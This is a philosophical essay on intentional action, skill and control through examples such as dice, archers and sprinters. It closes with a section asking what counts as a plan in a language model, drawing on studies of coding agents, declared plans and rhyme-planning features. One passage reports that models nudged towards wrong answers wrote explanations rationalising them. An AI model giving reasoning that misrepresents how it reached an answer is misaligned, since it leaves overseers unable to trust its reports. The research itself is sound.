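Shepherd's main counterexample concerns two sprinters, Dan and Dave, who have trained together since childhood. Their coach taught them exactly the same technique, and they hold all the same beliefs about sprinting. Dan can reliably run 100 metres in under ten seconds and Dave can't, because of physical differences such as the elasticity of their calf muscles. Their coach does not tell them their times or let them race each other, and each intends only to run fast. According to Shepherd, Dan intentionally runs 100 metres in under ten seconds and Dave can't, so their beliefs cannot explain the difference in ability.

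An intellectualist can reply that both men intentionally run fast, but that Dan does not intentionally beat ten seconds, because he neither intends to nor knows that he is doing it. Pavese also says that she is not concerned with differences in strength or fitness. Telling both men that their technique will get them under ten seconds, and asking them to do it, would not fix the example, because Dan's belief about how to run under ten seconds would then be true and Dave's would be false. So the case shows that success depends on more than belief, but it does not show that someone can act intentionally without knowing how.

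The claim that skill just *is* knowledge faces a more serious problem. If it were true, we would expect people to become more skilled exactly as they learn more or learn better methods. Shepherd replies that a person who knows less about a task than someone else may still be better at it because she has more control over the movements that matter most. Most people would call her the more skilled of the two.

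### Skilful action as intentional action

Pavese and Beddor argue for intellectualism about skill by a different route:

1. Whenever someone does something skilfully, she does it intentionally.
2. Whenever someone does something intentionally, certain intentions guide her, together with her knowledge of the means of doing it.
3. So whenever someone does something skilfully, her knowledge of the means helps to guide her.
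4. Skills guide skilful actions, so a person who is skilled at something knows the means of doing it.

The first premise draws on Gilbert Ryle's comparison of a clown who tumbles on purpose with a clumsy person who falls over. Only the clown tumbles skilfully. In the second premise, the "means" are a series of actions that make success likely enough. For a difficult task such as hitting a home run, even a fairly low probability may be enough.

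To show that a true belief about the means is not enough for intentional action, Pavese and Beddor describe Sam, who has to enter a ten-digit code to get out of an escape room. He is supposed to work out the digits by solving ten puzzles, but he irrationally believes that his favourite number will open the lock, and it does. In another case, a spy called Silvia must send a radio signal at exactly four o'clock. Her usually reliable clock stopped at four the day before, and she happens to look at it at four. Pavese and Beddor say that neither acts intentionally, because Sam does not know the code and Silvia does not know that it is time to send the signal. They add that nothing deviant happens between the intention and its fulfilment.

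A reliability theorist can reach the same verdicts without mentioning knowledge, because Sam and Silvia both used methods that would usually have failed. If the code could have been any ten-digit number, Sam's method would succeed once in ten billion tries. If Silvia's stopped clock has an ordinary twelve-hour face, it shows the right time for one minute in every 720.

The case of Susie is harder for Shepherd. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps her cigarette packet without noticing, and he can't stand the tapping. She reliably annoys him when she tries to, yet according to Pavese and Beddor she does so neither skilfully nor intentionally, because she doesn't know how she annoys him. On Shepherd's definition, she seems to annoy him intentionally. Her intention causes her to smoke, she controls her smoking,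 and her plan is a good one, since following it reliably annoys Joe. Shepherd could say that her behaviour matches only part of her plan, because she planned to annoy Joe with the smoke. But he would then have to explain why this mismatch matters so much, when an agent can be mistaken about many other things and still act intentionally.

Knowing the means of performing a task is not enough for skill. Mary, who has never swum, watches an Olympic swimmer and thinks that *that* is how to do the backstroke. She is right, but she can't do it. Pavese and Beddor reply that skill requires knowing the means under a *practical mode of presentation*, a way of representing the task that breaks it down into the most basic operations the agent can carry out and shows how to combine them. They also require the means and the representation to be good enough, since a cook who barely manages to follow the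 worst risotto recipe on the internet is not skilled at making risotto. They conclude that an agent is skilled at a task if and only if she knows a sufficiently good means of performing it under a sufficiently good practical mode of presentation.

But the knowledge must also guide the action. Davidson's climber knew that loosening his hold would rid him of the other man, so Pavese and Beddor would have to say that this knowledge helped to cause the movement of his hands without guiding it. Shepherd argues more generally that knowledge can cause behaviour deviantly, just as intention can. An agent needs control over how she uses what she knows, and we would still need an account of that control.

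### Carter and Shepherd's objections

Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, raise a similar worry about a stronger claim by Beddor and Pavese (2021). The claim is that someone is in control of what she is doing if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. Exercising such knowledge presumably involves carrying out an intention non-deviantly. The most natural way to explain non-deviance is to say that the agent has control, which makes the account circular.

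Carter and Shepherd also think that requiring knowledge for control demands too much. In one of Beddor and Pavese's examples, the goddess Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that she takes for a deer, and her arrow passes through it into a real deer behind. Beddor and Pavese say that she is not in control of shooting a deer because she does not know that she is doing so. In Carter and Shepherd's version, Artemis sees ten real deer and skilfully shoots one, unaware that invisible force fields protect the other nine. Many philosophers would deny that she knows she is shooting a deer, since she could so easily have picked a protected one. Yet the shot seems to be under her control.

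Shepherd's own theory does not clearly support this verdict, because what it implies depends on which circumstances we consider. She nearly always succeeds if we hold fixed which deer she aims at, but only about one time in ten if she might have aimed at any of them.

Carter and Shepherd have a stronger argument that does not depend on hidden force fields. The footballer Megan Rapinoe put 48% of her shots on target, excluding penalties, and the golfer Justin Rose holed 43% of his putts from ten to fifteen feet. Both figures were among the best in their sports, so it would be strange to say that these players had no control over their shots. But they missed more often than not, so they could hardly have known, as they took a shot, that it would succeed. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, make the same point about the baseball player Albert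 Pujols, who got a hit in 35.9% of his official turns at bat in 2003, when the average player managed 26.3%. They think he got many of those hits intentionally without knowing at the time that he was getting one. People can act intentionally when they could easily have failed, but knowledge requires a much lower risk of error.

This is a good objection to the 2021 claim, but Pavese and Beddor can accommodate it in their later paper, where they require only that the agent know the means. Pujols surely knows that swinging in a certain way gives him a reasonable chance of a hit, even if he doesn't know that he is getting one.

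Another of Carter and Shepherd's examples more directly concerns knowledge of the means. Ichiro, a skilled baseball player, faces someone who pitches underhand, as in softball. He has never seen this before and has no opinion about whether his usual method will work. He tries it anyway, and it works fairly well because of his reflexes and attention. He has considerable control over hitting the ball, although he did not know beforehand that his method was a way to hit it.

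Pavese and Beddor might reply that he knew his method had *some* chance of working, which may be enough for a difficult task. They already allow that a suitable degree of confidence can be a kind of knowledge, and use this to explain how a dog can know that it is likely to get a treat if it sits. But if a tentative guess about an unfamiliar pitch counts as knowing the means, the requirement that people know the means excludes much less than it first seemed to.

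Carter and Shepherd suggest that control usually explains what people know how to do, rather than the reverse. Jim believes that he can climb a wall by any of three routes, but two are too hard for him. He knows how to climb it only by the third, apparently because it is the only one on which he has enough control. The same may be true of Dan and Dave. If both believed that their technique would get them under ten seconds, the difference between Dan's legs and Dave's would explain why only Dan was right. But it would not explain why Dan's belief was more than a lucky guess, which is the part of knowledge that Pavese and Beddor need for cases such as Sam's.

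### What an agent needs besides success

Shepherd remarks that the best chess players in the world are computers, and that they are arguably not agents. A chess program can win nearly every game it plays, so he thinks a high success rate is not enough for skill. For him to count the program as skilled, it would need plan-states that belong to it as a whole and help cause its moves. It would also have to be good at making plans that suit its own abilities, across a wide range of positions. It would not need true beliefs about chess, or any beliefs at all. He thinks an animal could skilfully defend its burrow the first time it meets an intruder, without beliefs about how to do it.

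For Stanley and Williamson, the program's skill would depend on whether it is disposed to form knowledge fit to guide its moves. Pavese and Beddor would require it to know a good means of winning and to be guided by that knowledge when it plays. The practical mode of presentation may be the easier part for a computer. Pavese compares practical representations to computer programs, which can be more or less efficient and reliable. But the program would also have to represent its moves as likely to win, and be right about this by more than luck.

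Suppose one program worked out a winning method from thousands of games, while another got the same method through a copying error. Both choose their moves the same way and win equally often. An agent's history matters little in Shepherd's account, so if he counted the programs as agents, he would have no reason to call one more skilled than the other. Pavese and Beddor would have to ask whether the second program knows that its method works.

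## Is reliable success enough for control?

If control were just reliable success, an agent could get it by aiming at something likely to happen anyway. Mele and Moser describe Mike, who will win $20 if his next throw of two fair dice is anything but a double six. He throws the dice, meaning to avoid a double six, and gets a seven. Only one of the 36 possible throws is a double six, so his chance of success was 35 in 36, or about 97%. Shepherd puts it at about 92%, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

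Under Shepherd's definition PC, Mike has a great deal of control. His intention helps cause every throw, and across a large set of throws his success rate would be about 0.97. Mele and Moser deny that he has any control. They call his success "statistically reliable luck" because he has no control over which sides land face up, and they conclude that he has no control over whether a throw, once he makes it, is a double six.

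### The dice and the free throw

Shepherd is willing to say that Mike has control, and asks what reliable control could be other than a high propensity to succeed. Reliable control can't be the power to determine every detail of what one does, since nobody has that. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. We might say that Nash's misses are his own fault, because he could have made those shots if he had used his abilities properly, while Mike can't do anything about the dice.

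Shepherd imagines Nash answering that he does sometimes miss because he didn't take a deep breath or concentrate hard enough. But at other times, Nash says, he has done all he can and the probability of scoring is still less than 1. A process that usually works can misfire, or vary slightly more than the shot allows. If Nash took up Mike's game, he might come to see the dice in much the same way as his free throws.

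Shepherd concedes that his verdict on Mike is unintuitive. He thinks people resist it because the odds are rigid, Mike can't see how the dice produce their result, and he can't intervene after throwing them. But most intentional actions have parts like this. Nash can't steer the ball after it leaves his hand, and he knows very little about how his nerves and muscles produced the throw. If these features deprived Mike of control, they would deprive Nash of it too.

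However, Mike and Nash also differ in a way that Shepherd does not discuss. Nash could miss nearly every time if someone offered him money to, but Mike would still throw something else 35 times in 36 if someone offered him money for a double six. Where the ball goes depends on what Nash is trying to do, while how the dice land does not depend on what Mike is trying to do. Shepherd calls it an inessential detail that Mike needs no practice, and perhaps it is, but it seems to matter that practice could never make a difference.

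Shepherd's measure of control misses this because it keeps the plan fixed. He could treat Mike like the pianist who can play only one piece, and say that Mike has control over this plan but not over the dice in general. But the pianist's plan specifies which keys to press, and the piece would come out wrong if she pressed others, whereas Mike's plan gives him no way of throwing that is better than any other.

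### Raising the probability of success

Some philosophers, including Michael Costa in 1986, have proposed that an agent with control must be able to shift the probability of success in her favour. Nash can do this by concentrating, and Mike can't. Shepherd thinks Joshua Gert argued convincingly against this view in 2004. A counterexample is someone who triggers a device that has a 92% chance of killing another person. She can do nothing to raise that chance, but if the person dies, she has obviously killed him intentionally.

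She raised the probability of his death from almost nothing to 92% when she triggered the device, so the example doesn't show that raising the probability is irrelevant. But Mike also raised the probability of getting something other than a double six, since that probability would have been zero if he had left the dice on the table. Our conclusion about each of them depends on what we compare the success rate with.

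| Result | Agent acts, aiming at it | Agent acts, aiming at the opposite | Agent does not act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash's free throw goes in | 92% | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Mike throws something other than a double six | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| The device kills the victim | 92% | 92% | Close to 0% |

All three agents make a large difference compared with not acting, but only Nash makes a difference compared with acting and aiming at the opposite result. Neither comparison implies that the killer has control and Mike lacks it. We probably judge them differently because we compare them with different alternatives. We ask whether the killer brought about her victim's death rather than his survival, and he would have survived if she had left the device alone. Mike is going to throw in any case, so we ask whether he brought about a winning throw rather than a losing one.

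If this is right, we can keep Shepherd's account, but we have to state what the agent's success is an alternative to, as well as how often the agent succeeds. Mike controls whether there is a winning throw rather than no throw, but not whether his throw wins rather than loses. Likewise, the killer controls whether her victim faces the device, but not whether it works.

The device example might be persuasive partly because it involves a killing. *The Butler Problem Revisited* reports students' answers to questions about a man called Brown. Of those who read that Brown killed Smith, 92.5% said he did so intentionally, while 90% of those who read that he hoped to roll a six and did so said he did not roll it intentionally. We can test whether the killing matters by replacing the device with a vending machine that delivers a chocolate bar on 92% of attempts. Someone who presses the button and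 gets the chocolate still seems to have got it intentionally, so the verdict does not depend on anyone's death. The students' answers about the six are not evidence against Shepherd, because a one-in-six chance is not reliable success.

Gert suggests that people don't think someone like Mike acts intentionally because the thrower's plan does not represent the throw as causing the dice to land as they do. Shepherd replies that a plan could easily include this, and that Mike throws the dice in order to get a winning result. Quillien's more plausible explanation, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, is that people call an action intentional when they see a strong causal link between the agent's desire for an outcome and the outcome, and that they see only a weak link when the outcome is left to chance. Shepherd does not claim to capture ordinary judgments exactly, since he is trying to build a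 concept that is useful for theory. But a useful concept of control should presumably distinguish Nash from Mike in some way.

### The angel on the pin

Shepherd also considers an agent who, unlike Mike, could not have failed. An angel is balanced on the head of a pin, and the devil has afflicted it so that its intentions produce random movements. It therefore has little control over its behaviour in most circumstances, but its balance is so precarious that any movement will make it fall. The angel intends to make itself fall, with no more detailed plan, and falls. It would do so every time it formed this intention.

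Shepherd accepts that the angel's fall is non-deviant. The angel may fall in a million different ways, but all of them match its plan, and he sees no reason to object when success is easy. He compares the angel to a person who carries out a simple intention through events in her motor cortex that she knows nothing about.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who intends to lift her left hand would have lifted her right hand if she had intended that instead. If the angel had intended to wave, its arms and legs would still have moved at random and it would still have fallen. It would have fallen even if it had intended to sit still, provided that intention also produced a random movement. The angel therefore succeeds because it happens to intend the result that any of its plans would have caused.

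Sarah Paul, in her exchange with Shepherd in Frost and colleagues, argues that easy success is common in the standard examples of deviance. A single tremor is often enough to open a climber's hand, knock over a glass or, in an example from Harry Frankfurt, spill a martini. If nervousness leads reliably to success in these cases, Shepherd's conditions seem to count them as non-deviant. Paul thinks this is a mistake, because the movement could still come about deviantly or non-deviantly, however simple the plan and easy the success. The difference has to do with whether we can explain the movement by what the plan gives the agent reason to do or only by how much the plan unnerves him.

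Shepherd replies that the usual stories leave out too much to count as cases of easy success. When we hear about the jittery man and his martini, we compare what he did with a more controlled way of spilling it, which may even have been part of his plan. In a real case of easy success, the plan doesn't specify how to spill the drink, so no way of spilling it is more controlled than another. Shepherd also insists that Paul's distinction must make a difference to behaviour. If the plan's unnerving effect and its guiding effect led to the same behaviour in all circumstances, he thinks there would be no real distinction between them.

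The reply about missing details works for Mele's glass, because a shaking hand would often miss it. It works less well for the climber. Two climbers might both intend to let go of the rope. One opens his fingers, and the other panics at the thought of letting go, which always loosens his grip. Both succeed 99% of the time. Shepherd asks for a difference in behaviour. There would be one if each had intended to let go on the count of three, because only the calm climber would have waited. But Shepherd's conditions for non-deviance don't allow us to change the plan.

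He must therefore either allow a wider test or accept that the panicking climber lets go non-deviantly. His treatment of easy success commits him to the second option, as long as the climber's plan is as simple as the angel's. This is consistent, but it means he can no longer count as deviant a version of the example that first made deviance seem like a problem for causalism.

People can intentionally use reactions they can't control. An actor might make himself cry by thinking about the death of his dog, even though he couldn't stop the tears once they came. His plan includes the memory and its effect on him, whereas the climber's plan doesn't include the panic. Shepherd could use this difference to exclude the climber, by requiring a plan to include a route to the goal. The requirement would have to be loose, since nobody's plan for raising an arm includes the nerves involved, but if it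 were loose enough, it might admit the angel again.

### Robin's arrow

The problem is harder when a skilled agent succeeds in a strange way. In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have good reasons for a true belief but are right only by luck, so they don't seem to have knowledge. In what Miracchi calls a *systematic* Gettier case, bad luck threatens to ruin a performance and good luck reliably corrects it.

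In one of Miracchi's examples, Creola gets news of her friend Fred through their friend George. Fred tells George the opposite of what happened, and George, who also likes to play tricks, tells Creola the opposite of what he heard, so she always hears the truth. Creola believes George because she normally trusts what people tell her. If she had been more suspicious, she would have concluded that he was lying and been wrong about Fred. Her usual way of forming beliefs helps to explain why she is right, but Miracchi still means us to think that she doesn't know what Fred has been doing.

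Shepherd adapts a similar case about action from Ernest Sosa. Robin is an expert archer who hits targets that his friend John describes to him. This time the arrow has to curve around a bend. Unknown to Robin, a strange wind at the bend pushes it off course. The arrow's tail then grazes a tree, which puts the arrow back on course, and it hits the target. Robin had a plan and shot well, and in these exact circumstances shooting this way reliably works. Yet many people would say he did not hit the target intentionally.

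Sosa shares this intuition. On his view, intentional action requires a success that *manifests* the agent's competence. Full competence requires skill, good shape and a suitable situation. A driver, for example, must have the skill to drive, be awake and sober, and have a working car and a passable road. He acknowledges that the archer's skill helps to explain the success, since the arrow would have missed if released at the wrong speed or angle. But Sosa thinks a success that depends on lucky gusts does not come from competence in the right way.

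This brings back the phrase "in the right way", which the account was meant to explain. Sosa answers that manifestation is primitive, so we can't analyse it further but can recognise it by intuition. He compares the archer's competence with the fragility of a glass. If a ray strong enough to shatter an iron dumbbell breaks a glass just before it hits the floor, the glass does not manifest its fragility. The example is clear enough, but a primitive notion of manifestation doesn't help someone who is unsure about a case, or whose intuitions come from thinking about a different kind of agent.

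Shepherd thinks the intuition about Robin is misleading. We are told that the wind and the tree always cancel out, but we can't help imagining that the wind could have blown differently. If it could have, Robin was lucky, his success was unreliable, and Shepherd's conditions exclude it. If it couldn't have, the wind and the tree are just how things work in that place, and Robin hit the target intentionally. It doesn't matter that he can't intervene after he releases the arrow, because Shepherd has already rejected that requirement in Mike's case.

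Robin has a better claim to control than Mike does. If he had aimed at a different target or shot badly, he would presumably have missed this one, so his success depends on what he does with the bow. The remaining doubt is about what he knows. Suppose a golf course has a hidden slope that carries good shots towards the hole. A golfer who benefits from it on her first visit seems lucky. After a hundred visits she may still not know about the slope, but she has learned where to aim, and it is much more natural to credit her with the result. Shepherd would give her the same credit both times if her aim and the slope were equally reliable, because on his account credit depends on how well she would do across the circumstances, not on how she came to do it.

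### Grouping the cases

Shepherd's answer about Robin assumes that we can tell whether the wind might have blown differently. This is hard to tell because any single event belongs to many classes of events, and its probability depends on which class we use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

Suppose that on one afternoon in ten the wind blows just as it did for Robin, and he then hits the target 95% of the time. On the other afternoons it blows in other ways, and he hits the target 5% of the time. If we fix the type of afternoon, his success-rate is 95%. If we let the afternoon vary, it is only

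0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%

Robin's shot looks reliable relative to the narrower set and lucky relative to the wider one, although Robin and his arrow are the same in both cases. The same kind of choice determined whether Ann was lucky with her litmus paper and Artemis with her deer.

Building a comprehensive set outward from the actual occasion settled Tormund's case, because each of the two conflicting sets left out something about him. But Robin's two sets both include his actual shot and describe it correctly. They differ only in how much the weather may vary from that afternoon's.

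Fixing everything that affected success on the actual occasion would make Frankie's fluke count as a reliable success. A more promising rule is to fix the conditions that would still hold if the agent tried again, and vary the rest. The wind might last all afternoon, while the next pitch Frankie faces will almost certainly be different. This rule fits how we ordinarily test for luck, by asking someone to do it again. But we still have to decide whether "again" means in five minutes or next month.

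So anchoring the set in the actual occasion rules out some choices of set, but not all. On Shepherd's definition, Robin's success can be non-deviant relative to that afternoon and deviant relative to the year. We therefore can't say whether he hit the target intentionally until we know which set matters, and the definition doesn't specify this.

Frost sees a further danger in leaving this to the theorist. Building a causal model requires already knowing a lot about causes, and he suspects that this includes knowing which cases are deviant. Shepherd does not argue that theorists could build his models without that knowledge. A theorist could reduce the danger by choosing the set of circumstances before finding out how the behaviour came about, but she would still have to sort movements into pathways afterwards.

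### Causing and controlling

Reliability might be the wrong thing to measure, even if everyone agreed on the circumstances. Asma (2023) argues in *From causation to conscious control* that Shepherd fails to distinguish controlling something from merely causing it, and so does not solve the problem of deviant causation. She allows that Mike may need some capacity to throw dice, but agrees with Mele and Moser that he has no control over the result.

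Suppose a man who sleeps badly plans to stay awake until midnight. The plan makes him worry about the next day, and the worry keeps him awake. This happens nearly every time. He seems to meet all of Shepherd's conditions, because his success rate is high, his plan is among the causes, and worrying is a reliable way to stay awake. But if he had planned to be asleep by ten, he would have worried just as much and still been awake at midnight. The plan kept him awake, but it is hard to believe that he controlled whether he stayed awake.

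Asma looks to Elizabeth Anscombe for the difference. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves, and she called this practical knowledge. On this view, Davidson's climber may know how to let go of a rope, but he has no practical knowledge of loosening his hold while he loosens it, and has to discover that he has let go. Frankie doesn't understand the steps in hitting a home run, so he can't have practical knowledge of hitting one, and his success is an accident.

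These are good descriptions of the two men, but they don't yet explain control. Asma says that the climber's knowledge did not cause him to let go. But knowledge can also cause behaviour deviantly, as Shepherd argued against other knowledge-based theories. In an earlier paper that Asma discusses, Paul also argued that Anscombe's approach has its own form of deviance. An agent can know without observation both what she aims at and what she merely foresees as a side effect, so this kind of knowledge can't separate the two. Asma replies that *practical* knowledge is a specific kind of non-observational knowledge, and that it does separate them.

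Asma also takes Shepherd to suggest that control over an action means control regardless of the circumstances. She points out that even experts depend on them, since nobody could hit a home run without a decent bat and ball. A student who can give a great presentation only in favourable conditions can still control it in those conditions. Shepherd can agree with this, because PC measures control across a stated set of circumstances.

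Frost widens the gap between causing and controlling by imagining a world in which a jealous demigod stops every causal process and produces its usual effect himself. Frost says that every causal chain in this world is deviant, but success rates are the same as in ours, and Shepherd's models would work just as well. He concludes that Shepherd has moved past the problem of deviance without solving it. He contrasts Shepherd with Rowland Stout and John Hyman, who look for a solution in the nature of causation.

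Shepherd doubts that there is any special feature of causation to find. Stout claims that a deviant chain can't enter into the operation of a single mechanism, but Shepherd points out that many actions need several mechanisms to work together, and deviance can enter when they fail to coordinate. He says that if a solution has to identify such a feature, there isn't one, and we should learn to move past the problem. Frost's demigod is a weak objection to this position, because people in that world would still need to distinguish a steady reach from a tremor, and would presumably do so as we do. The man who stays awake is a stronger one, because his case shows a difference between causing and controlling within the ordinary world.

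### Control and clumsy success

Frost also argues that control in Shepherd's sense is not *necessary* for intentional action. He returns to Shepherd's last school basketball game, which an opponent won with a clumsy flip of the ball. Shepherd denies that the opponent scored intentionally, and if they had replayed the moment many times, the ball would usually have missed. But Frost points out that the opponent didn't throw the ball towards the basket by accident. He knew where he and the basket were, and the throw makes sense given what he wanted and believed. Frost thinks that people can occasionally, though not as a rule, do something intentionally in a clumsy and unrepeatable way.

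Frost anticipates that Shepherd might call this a rare success, in which an agent puts himself in a position to succeed and then succeeds through luck. But Shepherd counts rare successes as non-deviant, and he introduced the flip shot as an example of deviance, so he can't call it both deviant and a rare success. In his reply, Shepherd still holds that the opponent did not score intentionally, because the opponent had so little control over scoring. He adds that clumsy actions can involve some control, that the amount of control an intentional action requires varies by case, and that parts of what the opponent did were intentional.

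Frost's other example is a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires clumsily into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. Frost says that if he kills the victim, this is plainly intentional murder, however unreliable his movements are. Shepherd replies that moral judgments should not guide a theory of intentional action, and that someone might be fully responsible for a death without having caused it intentionally in Shepherd's sense.

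Changing the example supports Shepherd here. Suppose the same man fires into a dark room hoping to burst a balloon, and happens to burst it. It is much less obvious that he burst it intentionally, although his movements and chance of success are the same. He certainly fired the gun intentionally, and in the original story, the fact that he fired it to kill someone may be enough to explain why we blame him.

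The flip shot is harder to settle, because success at sport is often rare even for experts. Asma gives the example of an expert baseball player, citing a Baseball America figure that only 3.4% of batted balls become home runs. As with Bill's bullseyes, Shepherd can count such a player's home run as controlled if his other hits tend to come close. By the same test, the opponent had more control over his flip than Shepherd allows if most of his attempts would have hit the rim, but very little if they would have gone all over the court. The only evidence is Shepherd's memory of the shot, which he admits may not be accurate.

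## What could count as a plan in a language model

We can take it for granted that the opponent with the flip shot meant to score and that Mike meant to avoid a double six, but we can't assume that a language model has such an intention. Shepherd's measure of control compares behaviour with a plan-state, so we have to find something that functions as the model's plan before we can count its successes.

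He requires a plan-state to set a goal (*goal*), steer the agent there through its content (*guidance*), and belong to the agent as a whole (*ownership*). Four things might qualify: the user's instruction, a plan the model writes out before acting, an internal representation of an upcoming word, and a standing goal left by training.

### The user's instruction

A user's request for a sentence of exactly twelve words clearly represents a task to be done, and it helps cause the reply. Some instructions also describe how to reach the goal, as a recipe does, while others leave the method to the model.

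The main problem with treating an instruction in the context as the model's plan is that the plan may not be the model's own. If an editor tells a journalist to cut an article to 800 words, the journalist has a plan only once she intends to do it, and she might refuse. Models also sometimes refuse instructions that are still in the context, so the instruction looks more like a cause of the model's plan than the plan itself. Unlike the journalist, who has to remember what the editor said, the model has the instruction available while it writes. That doesn't make the instruction a plan, since a cook who keeps looking at a recipe still needs an intention to follow it.

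Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied how much guidance an instruction gives coding agents. Developers use "agent" for a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can issue commands, see the results and choose what to do next. Such a system may or may not be an agent in Shepherd's sense. Each agent had to repair a fault in real software, and the standard plan in its prompt had four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, change the code, and check the repair. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs by four models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and compared the standard plan with six variations and with no plan.

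They scored each run with a measure much like content approximation:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned steps that the agent takes, and order is the share that it takes in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of steps that aren't in the plan. If an agent with a four-step plan finds the code, changes it and stops, it has coverage of 2/4, an order score of 2/4 and fidelity of 1, which gives a compliance score of about 0.63.

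A high score does not show that the instruction guided the agent. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small, a coding model, still went through the standard steps in most runs, with some other steps in between. Like Pavese's lottery player, it would have done much the same without the plan.

When the instructed plan put changing the code before reproducing the fault, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the fault first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to changing the code, but it also tended to do that without a plan. The best evidence that the plan guided the models is that Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the fault less consistently when given a plan that omitted this step than when given no plan. The content of the plan therefore affected what they did, but it competed with habits from training. Repeating the standard plan every five steps also raised the success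 rates of all four models.

### A plan the model writes out

A written plan can contain the types of behaviour, the order and the goal that make up Brand's triple. It is also more plausibly the model's own than an instruction is, because the model produces it. But a model can write something that looks like a plan and then act as if it had not written it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary loop, with the plan in the context. The tasks were simulated household chores, two sets of website tasks, and software repairs. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed only if the agent took every checkable step in the stated order, even if it did other things in between.

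In their summary, the researchers say that agents followed the plan in 22–45% of runs on the household chores, the software repairs and one of the website sets. Their detailed figures for these tasks go as low as 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs. On the other website set, the rates were 42–68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household chores, the three models followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

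Part of this decline is expected, because a longer plan has more steps at which the model can depart from it. A model that kept to each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 52% of four-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. But Gemma-4's rate fell much more steeply, from 50% to 5%.

The exact rates may be unreliable because the checker agreed only weakly with human annotators. In a sample of 100 runs, its agreement with two annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. Liu and colleagues report agreement of 0.99, but their annotators only had to classify single actions by type of step. Judging whether a whole run followed a plan seems to be much harder.

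The written plan could still be a plan-state even if only 12% of runs matched it, since a plan-state needs only some causal potency, and people have intentions they seldom carry out. A low match rate shows that the agent has little control over its plan. The more basic worry is that the matching runs would have gone the same way without the plan.

Comparing success with and without a plan gives this worry some support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 44% of the household chores without a plan and 48% with one. On one of the website sets, it succeeded 5.8% of the time without a plan and 3.8% with one. The judged quality of a plan also had almost no correlation with success when the plan was only text in the context. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because another model judged the plans and rated nearly all of them highly, so the scores varied little.

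The results were very different when software enforced the plan. The researchers built several programs that each took a particular kind of plan and controlled the order of work. One divided the task into smaller goals and gave them to the model one at a time. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 84% of the household chores. With another, the model reached 92%, but that program tried several plans and kept the best attempt, so some of its advantage came from having more tries.

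Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which raises a similar question about whether that reasoning guides the answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. If the answer is in effect fixed before the reasoning starts, the written reasoning doesn't produce it. To find out whether a written plan guides a model, we would have to alter the plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

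### An internal representation of a coming word

A model might also have a plan that it never writes down. At each step, the network turns the context into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in these numbers, called a *feature*, that corresponds to a particular word or idea. They can weaken or strengthen the feature while the model writes and see what changes.

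In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. In their main example, which Maar and colleagues describe, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, since a comparison with "like" no longer made sense.

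The researchers could also insert a word that did not fit. When they strengthened the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the features. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect.

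*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for evidence of planning. A representation of a coming word must cause the model to produce that word later (*forward planning*), and it must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word (*backward planning*). Reading the coming word from the network's internal activity isn't enough, because researchers could probably do the same with a model that just wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which would not need to plan. Backward planning is close to Shepherd's guidance requirement, since it concerns how the model gets to its goal.

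In the simplest test, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it writes the word that calls for it. Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming word made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features in cases where the models had failed made them better at it.

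The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it, since the model was about as likely to reach that rhyme from the line it had originally written as from the altered one. They conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but hardly plan backward.

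Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models, including some from the same family. They also changed the internal activity at the end of the first line to switch the rhyme. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, and the altered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as the unaltered lines led to the old one.

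The two studies may disagree because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they asked it to complete a line, which could have hidden any help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test seems better for checking whether the earlier words in a line set up its ending.

But it is less clear that what they changed was a plan. In most of the models, the change had a strong effect only at the last word of the first line, so it may have been much like giving the model a different line to rhyme with. A poet whose first line ended in "pain" instead of "sick" would write a different second line, whether she had already chosen her rhyme or was just keeping the sound in mind.

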